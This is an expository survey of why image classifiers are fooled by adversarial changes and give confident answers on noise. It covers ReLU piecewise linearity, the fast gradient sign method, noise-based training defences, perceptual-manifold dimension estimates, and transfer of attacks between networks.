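Vision transformers can be fooled too, so convolution is not what makes networks vulnerable in the first place. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each into a list of numbers and then combines information from all the patches in every layer. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained transformers with patches 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide to about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and compared them with ResNet18, a convolutional network whose training they stopped at a similar accuracy. The changes that fooled the transformers had lower frequencies than those that fooled ResNet18. A transformer's first step is itself a kind of convolution, because it applies the same weights to every patch. When the researchers gave each patch its own weights, the frequencies fell further.

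The attacks still succeeded between 99.7% and 100% of the time across 18 networks, from linear and fully connected ones to transformers and ResNet18. A network's design influences what its adversarial changes look like, but every design in the comparison had them. Because the success rates are all so close to 100%, ranking the designs would require measuring the distance from each image to the nearest error in each network.

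## What a network says far from any training image

A slightly changed photograph is still close to the training images, but white noise and most other arrays are far from all of them. If the network consists of ReLU layers, we can work out the general form of its logits there without knowing anything about the training images. Far enough from the origin, each logit changes at a constant rate.

### Why the logits end in a straight line

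For any image, some of the network's ReLU neurons are active and the rest output zero. As long as the list of active neurons stays the same, every layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so all the layers together amount to a single formula:

f(x) = V · x + a

Here f(x) is the list of logits, V has one row of weights for each class, and a has one constant for each class. When a neuron switches on or off, V and a change, but the logits do not jump. The network is therefore piecewise linear. For example, a network with one input and two neurons can compute max(0, x) − 2 · max(0, x − 1). This output is zero for negative x, rises to 1 at x = 1, and then falls by 1 per unit. Both neurons stay on for all x beyond 1, so the output keeps falling at that rate as x grows.

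Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, point out that the same holds for networks with convolutions, skip connections, and average or max pooling. They then follow a ray, the path of αx as α grows and x stays fixed. Within a region where the earlier layers keep their settings, each neuron switches on or off at a flat surface. The inputs with the same active neurons therefore form a region with flat sides. Such a region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves it cannot return. Because the number of regions is finite, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.

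The training data influence where the regions begin and end, but only near the data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) illustrates this with small ReLU networks fitted to the curve x² between −3 and 3. More training points cut the error almost tenfold by moving the networks' bends to better places, while the number of bends hardly changed. There are no training points beyond 3 to produce another bend, so the last straight piece continues. If its slope is 6, the slope of x² at 3, the network gives 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. At x = 100 it gives 591 instead of 10,000.

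The convexity argument doesn't show how far out the last region starts. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove that for a two-layer ReLU network, the gap between the slope along a ray and its final value shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. Their proof assumes an infinitely wide, fully connected network trained in infinitesimally small steps with squared error as the loss. In their experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, predictions became almost linear immediately outside the range of the training data, with a straight line accounting for more than 99% of the variance.

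### Confidence along a ray

Suppose that in the last region the logit for "frog" rises by 0.5 per unit of distance and the logit for "cat" by 0.3, and that the two start out equal. After a distance t, frog leads by 0.2t, and with only these two classes its probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2t))

The probability of "frog" is 50% at the start, 88% at a distance of 10, 98% at 20 and above 99.99% at 50, although the input has not become any more like a frog. The softmax function converts a difference between logits into a ratio of probabilities, and when the difference grows linearly, the ratio grows exponentially.

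Hein and colleagues prove this for any number of classes. Let k be the class whose logit rises fastest along the ray through x, with weights v_k and constant a_k in the last region. Its probability at αx is

pₖ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−α(v_k − v_l) · x − (a_k − a_l)))

where the sum runs over all the other classes l. Since (v_k − v_l) · x is positive for each of them, every term shrinks to zero as α grows, and the probability tends to 1. The theorem requires that no region has two classes with identical rows in V. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a trained network would violate this condition, unless its output is constant anyway. Even then, the result covers only "almost any" direction, because two classes with different rows can still tie for the fastest rise along particular rays. Those rays have no volume in the input space.

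The constants a only delay the outcome. If cat starts three units ahead, frog catches up at a distance of 15 and reaches 88% at 25. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfident networks that divides all logits by a number T before the softmax, doesn't prevent this either. With T = 10 and no head start for cat, frog's lead grows by 0.02 per unit, so frog reaches 88% at a distance of 100 instead of 10 and passes 99.99% by 500.

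### Pixel values are bounded

An image can't move indefinitely along a ray, because each of its values must stay between 0 and 1. The largest value in a CIFAR-10-sized array of uniform noise is typically about 0.9998, so multiplying the array by even 1.001 pushes it out of range. A dim image can be scaled further, but no valid image is more than about 55.4 from the black one. Whether the last linear region begins within that distance, and how steeply the logits change there, depends on the network. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not apply directly to images because image values are bounded.

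They multiplied uniform noise by a factor α and looked for the smallest α at which an ordinary network gave some class 99.9% confidence. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Nearly all the resulting arrays had pixel values out of range.

Hein and colleagues then clipped the scaled noise back to the valid range, and between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped arrays still received more than 95% confidence. At a scaling factor of 8.1, every value above 0.12 becomes 1, so about 88% of the array is at its maximum. The theorem doesn't cover these arrays, because clipping moves them off their rays. The result is better read as separate evidence that choosing a brightness for random noise is enough to make valid images that have no recognisable content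 but that ordinary networks classify with high confidence.

### When a straight line is the right continuation

Extending a straight line is correct if the target function is itself linear in those directions. Xu and colleagues prove that their two-layer network converges everywhere to a target of the form β · x, with β fixed, if the training inputs come from a connected set that meets every direction from the origin. In a special case, the network needs only D mutually perpendicular inputs and their negatives, where D is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10 that would be 6,144 examples, far fewer than the 50,000 in the training set, but they would have to cover all 3,072 dimensions, including those in which photographs hardly vary.

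Xu and colleagues' experiments agree with the condition. Networks extrapolated linear targets well when the training data covered all directions, and much worse when one coordinate was constant or some coordinates always had the same sign. They failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets even with good coverage. The paper also relates the condition to photographs. If camels appear only in deserts, the training set has no camels against other backgrounds, and the network may extrapolate incorrectly to them.

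Image classification fails both requirements. If we measure pixel values from mid-grey, the negative of a photograph x is −x, with light and dark exchanged. A person can recognise the cat in both, but β · x has opposite signs for the two. Photographs also cover few directions, as the earlier variance figures for CIFAR-10 indicate. No class is correct along a ray through noise, though the straight line happens to give the right answer along some other rays. For example, along the ray from black through a dim photograph of a cat, the picture only gets brighter, so a steadily growing lead for "cat" is correct until pixels start to saturate.

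How well the training images cover a region may matter in the network's learned features as well as in pixel space. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) describes each image by its tangent features, which record how the network's output would respond to a small change in each weight. After a network was trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, those five classes formed separate clusters in tangent-feature space, while the unseen digits 5 to 9 stayed mixed. In a test on printed digits, accuracy was higher where the tangent features were more similar to those of the training images.

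### Noise tests and radial basis functions

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had already blamed linearity for confident classifications of noise. They gave Gaussian noise to several classifiers and counted an error whenever any class received a probability above 50%, since none of the classes was present. Most of their networks were maxout networks, which are also piecewise linear because each neuron outputs the largest of several linear functions.

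| Classifier | Size of the noise images | Share with a class above 50% | Average confidence on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |
| Maxout with softmax | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout with a separate yes/no output per class | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression (no hidden layer) | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial-basis-function network | MNIST | 0% | – |

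These results are old and come from small networks, and because Gaussian noise is unbounded, some of the arrays were not valid images. The radial-basis-function network was tested only on MNIST-sized noise, so the fair comparison is with the 98.35% in the table, not the 93.4%.

A radial-basis-function (RBF) network responds to how close an input is to stored points, instead of to how far it lies in some direction. In Hein and colleagues' version the stored points are the training images x₁, …, x_N, and the logit for class k is

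fₖ(x) = Σ αₖₗ · exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

The coefficients αₖₗ can be positive or negative, and γ controls how quickly the response dies away. Far from every training image, all the exponentials are close to zero, so all the logits are too, and the softmax gives each of the K classes about 1/K. Hein and colleagues prove that every probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training image satisfies

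r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε))

where A is the largest total difference between the coefficients of two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, a distance of 2.64 is enough to bring every class between 9% and 11%.

The same locality makes RBF networks poor classifiers of photographs. Shifting a cat a few pixels can move the image a long way in L2 norm, and the response then fades although the cat is still there. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. Linear units respond to every input in a certain direction, which helps them recognise new examples but makes them respond too strongly to unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers tried to train deeper networks with a more local response, the networks that resisted adversarial changes had high error even on their training images.

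Random noise gets very uneven labels. The convolutional network labelled 49.7% of its false positives on CIFAR-10-sized noise as frogs, and none as airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships or trucks. Earlier in 2014, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had used tens of thousands of generations of simulated evolution to produce "fooling images", meaningless to people, that a network confidently assigns to a chosen class. Goodfellow and colleagues needed only one step, which moved a noise sample in the direction that raises the chosen class's probability. This succeeded 75.3% of the time on average. The rate was 24.7% for airplanes and 100% for trucks, although the network had not labelled any of the unaltered noise a truck. So the labels of random noise are a bad guide to which classes an attacker can produce from it.

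### Training for low confidence on noise

Including noise in the training set can suppress a network's confident answers on noise. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images, made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing values at random and then blurring the result. On these images they penalised the logarithm of the highest class probability, which is smallest when all the classes are equally likely. They called this method confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA).

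A second version, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), first uses gradient steps to search around each noise image for a more confidently classified one. It may change each value by up to 0.3. The penalty then applies to the array the search has found. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, these were the average confidences in the top class:

| Input | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
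| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise after a search for high confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

Test error was 8.87% for both ordinary training and CEDA and 8.44% for ACET, so accuracy did not suffer. But training on plain noise protected the CIFAR-10 network only against plain noise. Goodfellow and colleagues found the same in 2014, when a single gradient step still produced confident errors in a network they had trained to make none on Gaussian noise. ACET withstood the search on all four datasets. Neither method lowered the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs mostly show other objects, so low confidence on noise doesn't mean the network will be unsure about unfamiliar photographs.

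The ray theorem still applies after ACET because the network remains piecewise linear. The median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. Among noise images that were scaled and then clipped, the share with more than 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2% for the house-number network.

### Drift towards a constant answer

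Even without such training, networks are often less confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) report in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions tend towards a constant close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the best prediction that ignores the input. For a classifier with the usual loss, this is the share of each class in the training set, which is 10% per class for CIFAR-10.

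They tested eight datasets, seven of images and one of text, with changes such as blur and noise, drawings in place of photographs, and patients from other countries. To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. They then averaged the distance between each prediction and the constant prediction over the set. The less familiar the inputs, the smaller this distance tended to be, for both convolutional networks and transformers and for three loss functions.

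Kang and colleagues attribute the effect to the size of the signal inside the network. Trained weight matrices respond strongly to the few directions in which the features of training images lie. Features of unfamiliar images lie partly outside these directions, so each multiplication leaves a weaker signal, and the biases, which do not depend on the input, come to dominate. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero and used only the biases, the network's output was close to the optimal constant solution. They also prove that features outside a narrow set of directions lead to small outputs, but only for simplified networks without biases in the hidden layers and for inputs with a norm of at most 1.

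This limit on the norm helps to reconcile the drift with the ray theorem. Kang and colleagues change the kind of image but keep its norm within the usual range, while Hein and colleagues multiply a fixed image by ever larger numbers. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by α > 0 multiplies every logit by α. Suppose such a network has two classes, and the higher logit leads by 5 on a familiar image but by only 0.2 on an unfamiliar one. Its confidence is then 99.3% on the familiar image and 55% on the unfamiliar one, which is consistent with the drift. Multiplying the unfamiliar image by 50 raises the lead to 10 and the confidence above 99.99%, as the ray theorem implies.

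For valid images, the drift is the more relevant pattern as long as nobody chooses the input to exploit the network, but it is only a tendency and sometimes a weak one. Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network was less confident on noise than on photographs, but its average confidence on noise was still 82.5%, far above the 10% of a uniform guess. An average can also hide individual failures. In an example from *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a standard convolutional network labelled a rotated handwritten 8 as a 6 with 99.95% confidence.

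Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to this drift towards a constant answer. When they added random bright and dark pixels to photographs of faces, a network that estimates age moved away from the constant and predicted higher ages, perhaps because it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Handwritten digits with adversarial changes were another exception. By their measure, these digits were less like the training images than the originals were, yet the signal inside the network was stronger and the predictions were further from the constant. An attacker who follows the gradient pushes the input in the few directions to which the weights respond, so the drift doesn't protect against someone who can choose the input.

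This drift can still be useful when inputs become unfamiliar by accident. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict a reward of +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is (1 − 9 × 4)/10 = −3.5, so a network whose predictions drift towards the averages will abstain, since 0 is the higher reward. The network abstained more often as the images became noisier, whereas a standard classifier never abstained, because abstaining is never the correct label in its training data.

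### How much of the input space one class takes up

Salvatore and colleagues estimated the dimension of the set of inputs that a search can reach. They defined a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all valid arrays to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%. To sample the manifold for "cat", they started with an array of uniform noise and computed the gradient of log p(cat | x) with respect to the pixels. They took a step along the gradient, clipped the values to the range from 0 to 1, and repeated until the probability exceeded 90%. They used up to a million samples and two estimators, the participation ratio and the 2NN method.

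The perceptual manifolds of a standard network with 94.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images. The 2NN method gave at least 500, compared with about 20 for natural images. For a standard ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, with a threshold of 80%, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a network confidently assigns to a class exponentially many arrays that no person would put there. They call this exponential misalignment.

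Salvatore and colleagues found much the same in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. CLIP turns an image and a text into two vectors and scores the match by the cosine of the angle between them. A photograph of a cat and a vague caption such as "an image of a cat" typically score about 0.3, and white noise scores about 0.25. They required a score of at least 0.6. For 32 × 32 pixel images, the participation ratio was 2,650 for a cat caption and 2,652 for a truck caption. For 224 × 224 pixel images, it was over 135,000.

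The control caption was a string of random letters. The dimension of its perceptual manifold was statistically indistinguishable from those for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", so the dimension can't reveal much about what CLIP has learned about bedrooms. The samples looked like noise in every case. CLIP's scores can therefore be twice as high for noise-like arrays as for real photographs, whether or not the caption means anything.

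To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues use a toy model in which the perceptual manifold is a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions and a random centre. The expected squared distance from a random point in the input space is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Two independent uniform values differ by 1/6 in squared distance on average, and the ellipsoid can't make up any of that difference. The second term is what remains within the ellipsoid's own dimensions if the point lies beyond its surface.

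With D = 3,072 and semi-axes between 6 and 30, R is about 19.3. A 20-dimensional ellipsoid is then at a squared distance of about 509, almost as far away as another random point (512). For an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions, the formula gives 11, but it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere, and Salvatore and colleagues report a value of about 50. This is a distance of about 7, still four times the L2 length of the largest change that the usual limit of 8/255 permits. The toy model explains why a region with more dimensions should be closer, but not why adversarial changes are as small as they are.

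The trend also appears in real networks. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking by robust accuracy, which is the share of test images a network still classifies correctly under strong attacks within the 8/255 limit. Nearly all had undergone some form of adversarial training. Networks with higher robust accuracy had perceptual manifolds that were lower in dimension and further from random noise. The squared distance was close to zero for standard networks and about 600 for the networks whose manifolds had the lowest dimensions. ImageNet networks followed the same pattern.

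The most robust CIFAR-10 networks still had an average participation ratio of about 250, roughly 25 times that of natural images. A few of their classes had lower ratios. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the perceptual manifolds for horse, dog and deer had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and samples from them looked recognisably like those animals. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 and the samples looked like noise.

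### Does starting from noise inflate the estimate?

For standard networks it almost certainly does. The search stops as soon as the probability passes 90%, and the distance results indicate that it stops almost where it began, so the samples are little more than the starting noise. Uniform noise varies equally in all D directions, so its true participation ratio is D. An estimate from N samples is lower, about D/(1 + D/N). With a million samples, this is 3,063 for CIFAR-10's input space and about 130,800 for a 224 × 224 image. Noise alone, without a network, therefore gives nearly the same figures as the two standard networks.

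Other measurements by Salvatore and colleagues also suggest that samples from standard networks resemble noise. The samples' variances cluster near 0.1 in every direction, close to the variance of uniform noise, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. The samples also contain all spatial frequencies equally, like white noise and unlike natural images.

"Dimension" has two meanings here, which is part of the difficulty. The probability of a class changes continuously with the pixels, so if an array has a probability above 90%, every array close enough to it does too. In the strict sense, then, every nonempty perceptual manifold has all 3,072 dimensions, even for the most robust networks. The other meaning is the participation ratio of the samples, which depends on where the search starts.

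Salvatore and colleagues also started the search from natural images of other classes. The distances were slightly shorter than those from noise, and the two were correlated across networks. The comparison did not include dimensions. If a standard network's samples stay as close to starting photographs as they do to starting noise, their participation ratio should be close to that of photographs, around 10 rather than 3,060.

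The finding about distance doesn't depend on the estimate of dimension. In a standard network, the arrays it confidently classifies as cats lie close to both random noise and photographs of other things. For the most robust networks, the figure of 250 is also more informative about the network, because the search has to move so far that the starting noise no longer dominates. That figure could be too low, since gradient ascent may lead many different starting points to the same few easy patterns and miss the rest of the region. But the correlation between dimension and distance across the 18 networks is weaker evidence than it looks, because samples that barely move from the noise will have both a short distance and a high participation ratio.

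## Why linear extrapolation fails close to an image

An adversarial change alters each pixel by only a few grey levels, so its effect on the score can't build up over a long distance, as the effect of moving along a ray does. It has to be the sum of small contributions from thousands of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 explanation starts from this sum.

### Small changes that add up

Take a linear classifier with the score s(x) = w · x + b, and a change δ that may alter each value by at most ε. The score then changes by w · δ, a sum with one term per coordinate. Each term is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The largest possible increase is therefore

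ε · (|w₁| + … + |w_D|) = ε · m · D

where m is the mean absolute weight. Reversing all the signs gives the largest decrease.

With ε = 8/255 and m = 0.01, the score can change by about 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and by about 47 for a 224 × 224 image, which has 150,528. If the signs of δ are random instead, most of the terms cancel. When all the weights have an absolute value of 0.01, the typical change is ε · m · √D, or 0.017 for the small image and 0.12 for the large one. Matching the signs of δ to those of the weights thus changes the score 55 or 388 times as much, although both perturbations alter every value by the same amount.

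The same reasoning works for other norms. If the L2 norm of δ is limited to ε, the best direction is w and the score rises by ε · ‖w‖₂. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still presents this calculation and calls it "the cleanest explanation" of why adversarial examples are more than numerical accidents.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single weight vector, but near an image x with label y its loss J is approximately

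J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + δ · ∇ₓJ(x, y)

The gradient with respect to the pixels takes the place of w, so the change that raises the approximate loss most is

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which made the network classify the panda as a gibbon. It needs only one gradient, computed by backpropagation, the same procedure used to compute gradients in training. For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst change exactly. For a deep network, it works well only if the gradient is roughly the same at the end of the step as at the image, so its success rate is a rough test of linearity.

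In 2014, FGSM with ε = 0.25 gave a maxout network an error rate of 89.4% on MNIST, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong labels. Softmax regression reached 99.9% error with an average confidence of 79.3%. A convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of altered CIFAR-10 images. These figures are old and come from small networks. An ε of 0.25 is also a quarter of the brightness range. Goodfellow and colleagues defend a change that large by arguing that an MNIST pixel is in effect either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits.

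They also trained maxout networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size. FGSM still caused 86.2% error when the noise randomly added or subtracted ε at each pixel, and 90.4% when they drew the noise uniformly between −ε and ε. This training helped so little because the effects of random noise on different pixels mostly cancel. The noise barely moves the score, so adding it to the training digits has little effect on the weights the network learns.

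### What the slope was fitted to

An artificial example shows where the extrapolation goes wrong. Suppose that at each of the 3,072 values, cat photographs are on average two brightness levels (out of 256) brighter or darker than truck photographs. Individual photographs vary at each value with a standard deviation of 60 levels. The example also treats the values as independent, which real pixels are not. A classifier using only one value would be right 50.7% of the time.

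A linear classifier can add up these faint differences. One such classifier has a weight of +0.01 wherever cats are brighter than trucks and −0.01 wherever they are darker, with its boundary midway between the classes. Cats score 0.12 on average and trucks −0.12, each with a standard deviation of 0.13, and the classifier is right 82% of the time.

Shifting every value of a typical cat picture by eight levels towards the trucks changes each one by about an eighth of its standard deviation. A person can still recognise the cat by its outline, but the score falls from 0.12 to −0.84, more than five standard deviations below the average truck. The classifier is more confident that the altered cat is a truck than it is about almost any real truck. This may partly explain why classifiers mislabel adversarial examples with such high confidence.

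The slope is correct for photographs, where a lower score means a truck is more likely because the faint differences in brightness occur with wheels and windows. Training fits the slope to this variation along the manifold. The attacker changes the brightness pattern without adding wheels or windows, and the classifier still applies the same slope. The true label stays constant in this direction, so the correct slope would be zero, but the training loss includes no such images.

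### Tanay and Griffin's objections

Tanay and Griffin object that a large number of dimensions does not by itself make a classifier easy to fool, because the score of an unaltered image can also grow with dimension. They enlarged the 3s and 7s of MNIST from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the dimension by 51, and trained a support vector machine on each size. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing these by the square root of the number of pixels gives 0.16 and 0.155 per pixel, so the large images were about as hard to attack as the small ones.

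The objection also applies to the figures of 0.96 and 47. If the faint differences between cats and trucks extended over 150,528 values with the same weights, the attack would lower the score by 47, but the average cat would score 5.9 instead of 0.12. In both cases, the attack lowers the score by eight times the average cat's score.

Some linear classifiers are hardly vulnerable to adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin give an artificial problem in which the right half of each image is either black or white. They used 100 × 100 images, and the classifier learned weights near 1 for the 5,000 pixels on the right and near 0 for the rest. A change of 8/255 at every pixel moves the score by about 157, but an image with a black right half is 2,500 from the boundary. At the boundary that half is mid-grey, so people can't tell the class either.

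Tanay and Griffin's last objection is about how the changes look. The changes that fooled simple linear classifiers on MNIST were easy to see and resembled the average 3 minus the average 7, while those that fooled GoogLeNet were nearly invisible and looked like noise. This objection is weaker, because faint, noise-like changes also fooled their own overfitted classifiers.

What remains of the linear explanation is a formula for the distance. The smallest L∞ change that takes an image to the boundary of a linear classifier is

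|s(x)| / (|w₁| + … + |w_D|)

Linearity explains how thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large change in the score. Whether that change is enough to cross the boundary depends on the ratio of ordinary images' scores to the sum of the absolute weights, which depends on the data and the training. Frozen weights, overfitting and reliance on faint differences all make this ratio smaller.

The number of dimensions can still matter indirectly, because having more of them lets a classifier use smaller differences. With 49 times as many independent values, an average difference of 2/7 of a level between cats and trucks would give the same 82% accuracy. An attacker could then move the typical cat to the boundary by changing each value by 1/7 of a level instead of a whole level. Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits do not test this, because interpolated pixels add no information about the digit.

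More recent work on linear classifiers also finds that vulnerability depends on more than linearity. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) varies overparameterisation, the number of adjustable weights relative to the amount of training data. As overparameterisation increased, small changes that preserve the true label moved more points across the decision boundary. The total error under such changes still fell, because the models made fewer mistakes on unaltered inputs. A two-layer ReLU network with 256 hidden neurons showed the same pattern.

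### Too linear or too non-linear?

Szegedy and colleagues had suspected the opposite cause in 2013. They suggested that deep networks are so non-linear that tiny pockets of error lie scattered near every image, as rational numbers lie among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues answered that networks are too linear. Both descriptions can be true at different distances from an image. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, distinguish three scales:

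| Scale | Size of the change | Behaviour of a ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Microscopic | Too small to switch any neuron on or off | Exactly linear |
| Mesoscopic | About the distance to an adversarial example | In dispute |
| Macroscopic | Comparable to the norm of the image itself | Strongly non-linear |

The microscopic row follows from piecewise linearity. The macroscopic row follows from a comparison of accuracies. The purely linear networks in the experiments on filter size classified at most 41% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, while a standard deep network classifies about 95% correctly. The standard network could not reach that accuracy if it were close to linear across the distances between photographs.

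At the mesoscopic scale, the clearest results are proofs about networks with random weights. Bubeck and colleagues consider a two-layer network that classifies inputs of norm √D by the sign of its single output. With high probability, the output and the norm of its gradient are both of order 1, whatever D is. Over a distance R, the gradient changes by at most about R/√D, up to logarithmic factors. For D = 3,072, a step of length 2 would change it by roughly 4%. The output therefore falls almost linearly, and one gradient step of constant length, about √D times shorter than the input, reverses its sign.

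With ReLU neurons, the gradient jumps each time a neuron switches on or off. The jumps have random signs and largely cancel, provided the network has somewhat more neurons than inputs, but not exponentially many. In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) prove a similar result for a wider class of neurons.

Daniely and Mehalel extend the result to convolutional networks in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. Their proof relies on three facts, each of which holds with high probability. The output is at most some constant a, the gradient at the image has norm at least C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The slope therefore stays at 2C/3 or more, so moving that distance against the gradient at the image lowers a positive output by at least 4a/3, enough to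 make it negative. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, layer widths that do not grow much, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

But these are all untrained networks. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) proves that a trained two-layer network is nearly linear in directions perpendicular to a flat subspace that contains all the data. Training doesn't change the weights in those directions, so the argument for random networks still applies.

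They also measured how much the gradient changes between a test image and nearby points, using a convolutional network for CIFAR-100 and a transformer for ImageNet. The gradient hardly changed in random directions. It changed more along its own direction, but by nearly the same proportion for both networks, although the ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many dimensions. In most of their examples, a linear approximation at the image closely predicted the logits between the image and the nearby points.

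The attack by Melamed and colleagues indirectly tests whether the gradient at an image predicts which class is nearest. In a linear classifier, the L2 distance to a rival class is its deficit in logits divided by the norm of the difference between the two classes' gradients. A rival that trails by 3 with a norm of 3 is at distance 1, so it is nearer than one that trails by 2 with a norm of 1. Melamed and colleagues used this estimate, computed at the original image, to choose nine target classes for an iterative attack. On the ImageNet transformer, this reduced robust accuracy to 59.84%, compared with 59.94% when the targets were the nine classes with the highest logits. The gain is tiny, but the successful targets were much more concentrated at the top of the new ranking, which suggests that the gradient at the original image helps predict the nearest class.

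The main weakness of these experiments is that they used only adversarially trained networks, and adversarial training flattens the boundary. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 had more curved boundaries than adversarially trained ones, and that the type of training affected curvature much more than the architecture or accuracy did. Melamed and colleagues also acknowledge that the success of iterative attacks shows ordinary networks are not entirely linear at this scale.

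Paiton and colleagues also tested the idea that errors lie in isolated pockets, and their results are hard to reconcile with it. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, and in the ordinary network the changes to the image were still not noticeable at the fiftieth direction. The boundary was also mostly close between these directions, although for the ordinary network as few as 40% of the sampled directions reached it within the valid range of pixel values.

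Paiton and colleagues count this as support for Goodfellow and colleagues, who had predicted that adversarial examples fill broad regions. It supports that prediction, but it is also evidence against strict linearity. In an exactly linear classifier with ten classes, only nine independent directions change the differences between the logits. Once the search has used those nine, no direction perpendicular to them leads to the boundary at any distance. A network with fifty perpendicular directions that lead to a nearby boundary must be considerably nonlinear within the distance of an adversarial example. An ordinary trained network is therefore close enough to linear for one gradient step to work often, but less linear than the theorems about random weights suggest.

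### Transfer between networks

Frozen random weights and the dimpled boundary both left open why a change made for one network often fools another. The linear explanation has an answer. Suppose the attacker uses the signs of w against a second classifier with weights w′, all of size m. If a share q of the signs agree, the second score moves by

(2q − 1) · ε · m · D

If only 55% of the signs agree, the change has a tenth of its full effect. For the 224 × 224 image in the earlier example, that is 4.7, or 39 times what random signs typically produce. So a change can transfer between two networks that are not very similar.

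Goodfellow and colleagues propose that the signs agree because networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier. The cats and trucks with faint brightness differences show how this could happen. If each classifier sets the sign of a weight by which class is brighter at that pixel in its own training sample, it gets about 95% of the signs right with 5,000 photographs per class. Two classifiers trained on separate samples then agree on 91% of the signs. A change designed for one moves the other's score by 0.79, while the average cat scores only 0.11.

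To test their proposal, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits with a deep maxout network and gave them to two shallow classifiers. Softmax regression, which is linear, chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 54.6% of the time, and a radial-basis-function network did so 16.0% of the time. Differences in how often the classifiers make errors distort this comparison. Softmax regression agreed with the maxout network on 84.6% of the digits they both misclassified, and the corresponding figure for the radial-basis-function network was 54.3%.

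The higher agreement with the linear classifier fits the hypothesis. However, choosing at random among the nine wrong classes would give only 11% agreement, so 54.3% is also high for a network designed to respond locally. Goodfellow and colleagues infer that this network behaves partly linearly too. Alternatively, some digits may resemble each other, so that most classifiers mistake a damaged 4 for a 9. The test doesn't compare these errors with errors on digits damaged in other ways, which would help separate the two explanations.

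Transfer was stronger between networks of the same kind. In one test, twelve maxout networks, trained from different random starts, classified MNIST images by vote. Changes to the images designed to fool the whole group caused a 91.1% error rate, and changes designed to fool only one member still caused 87.9%.

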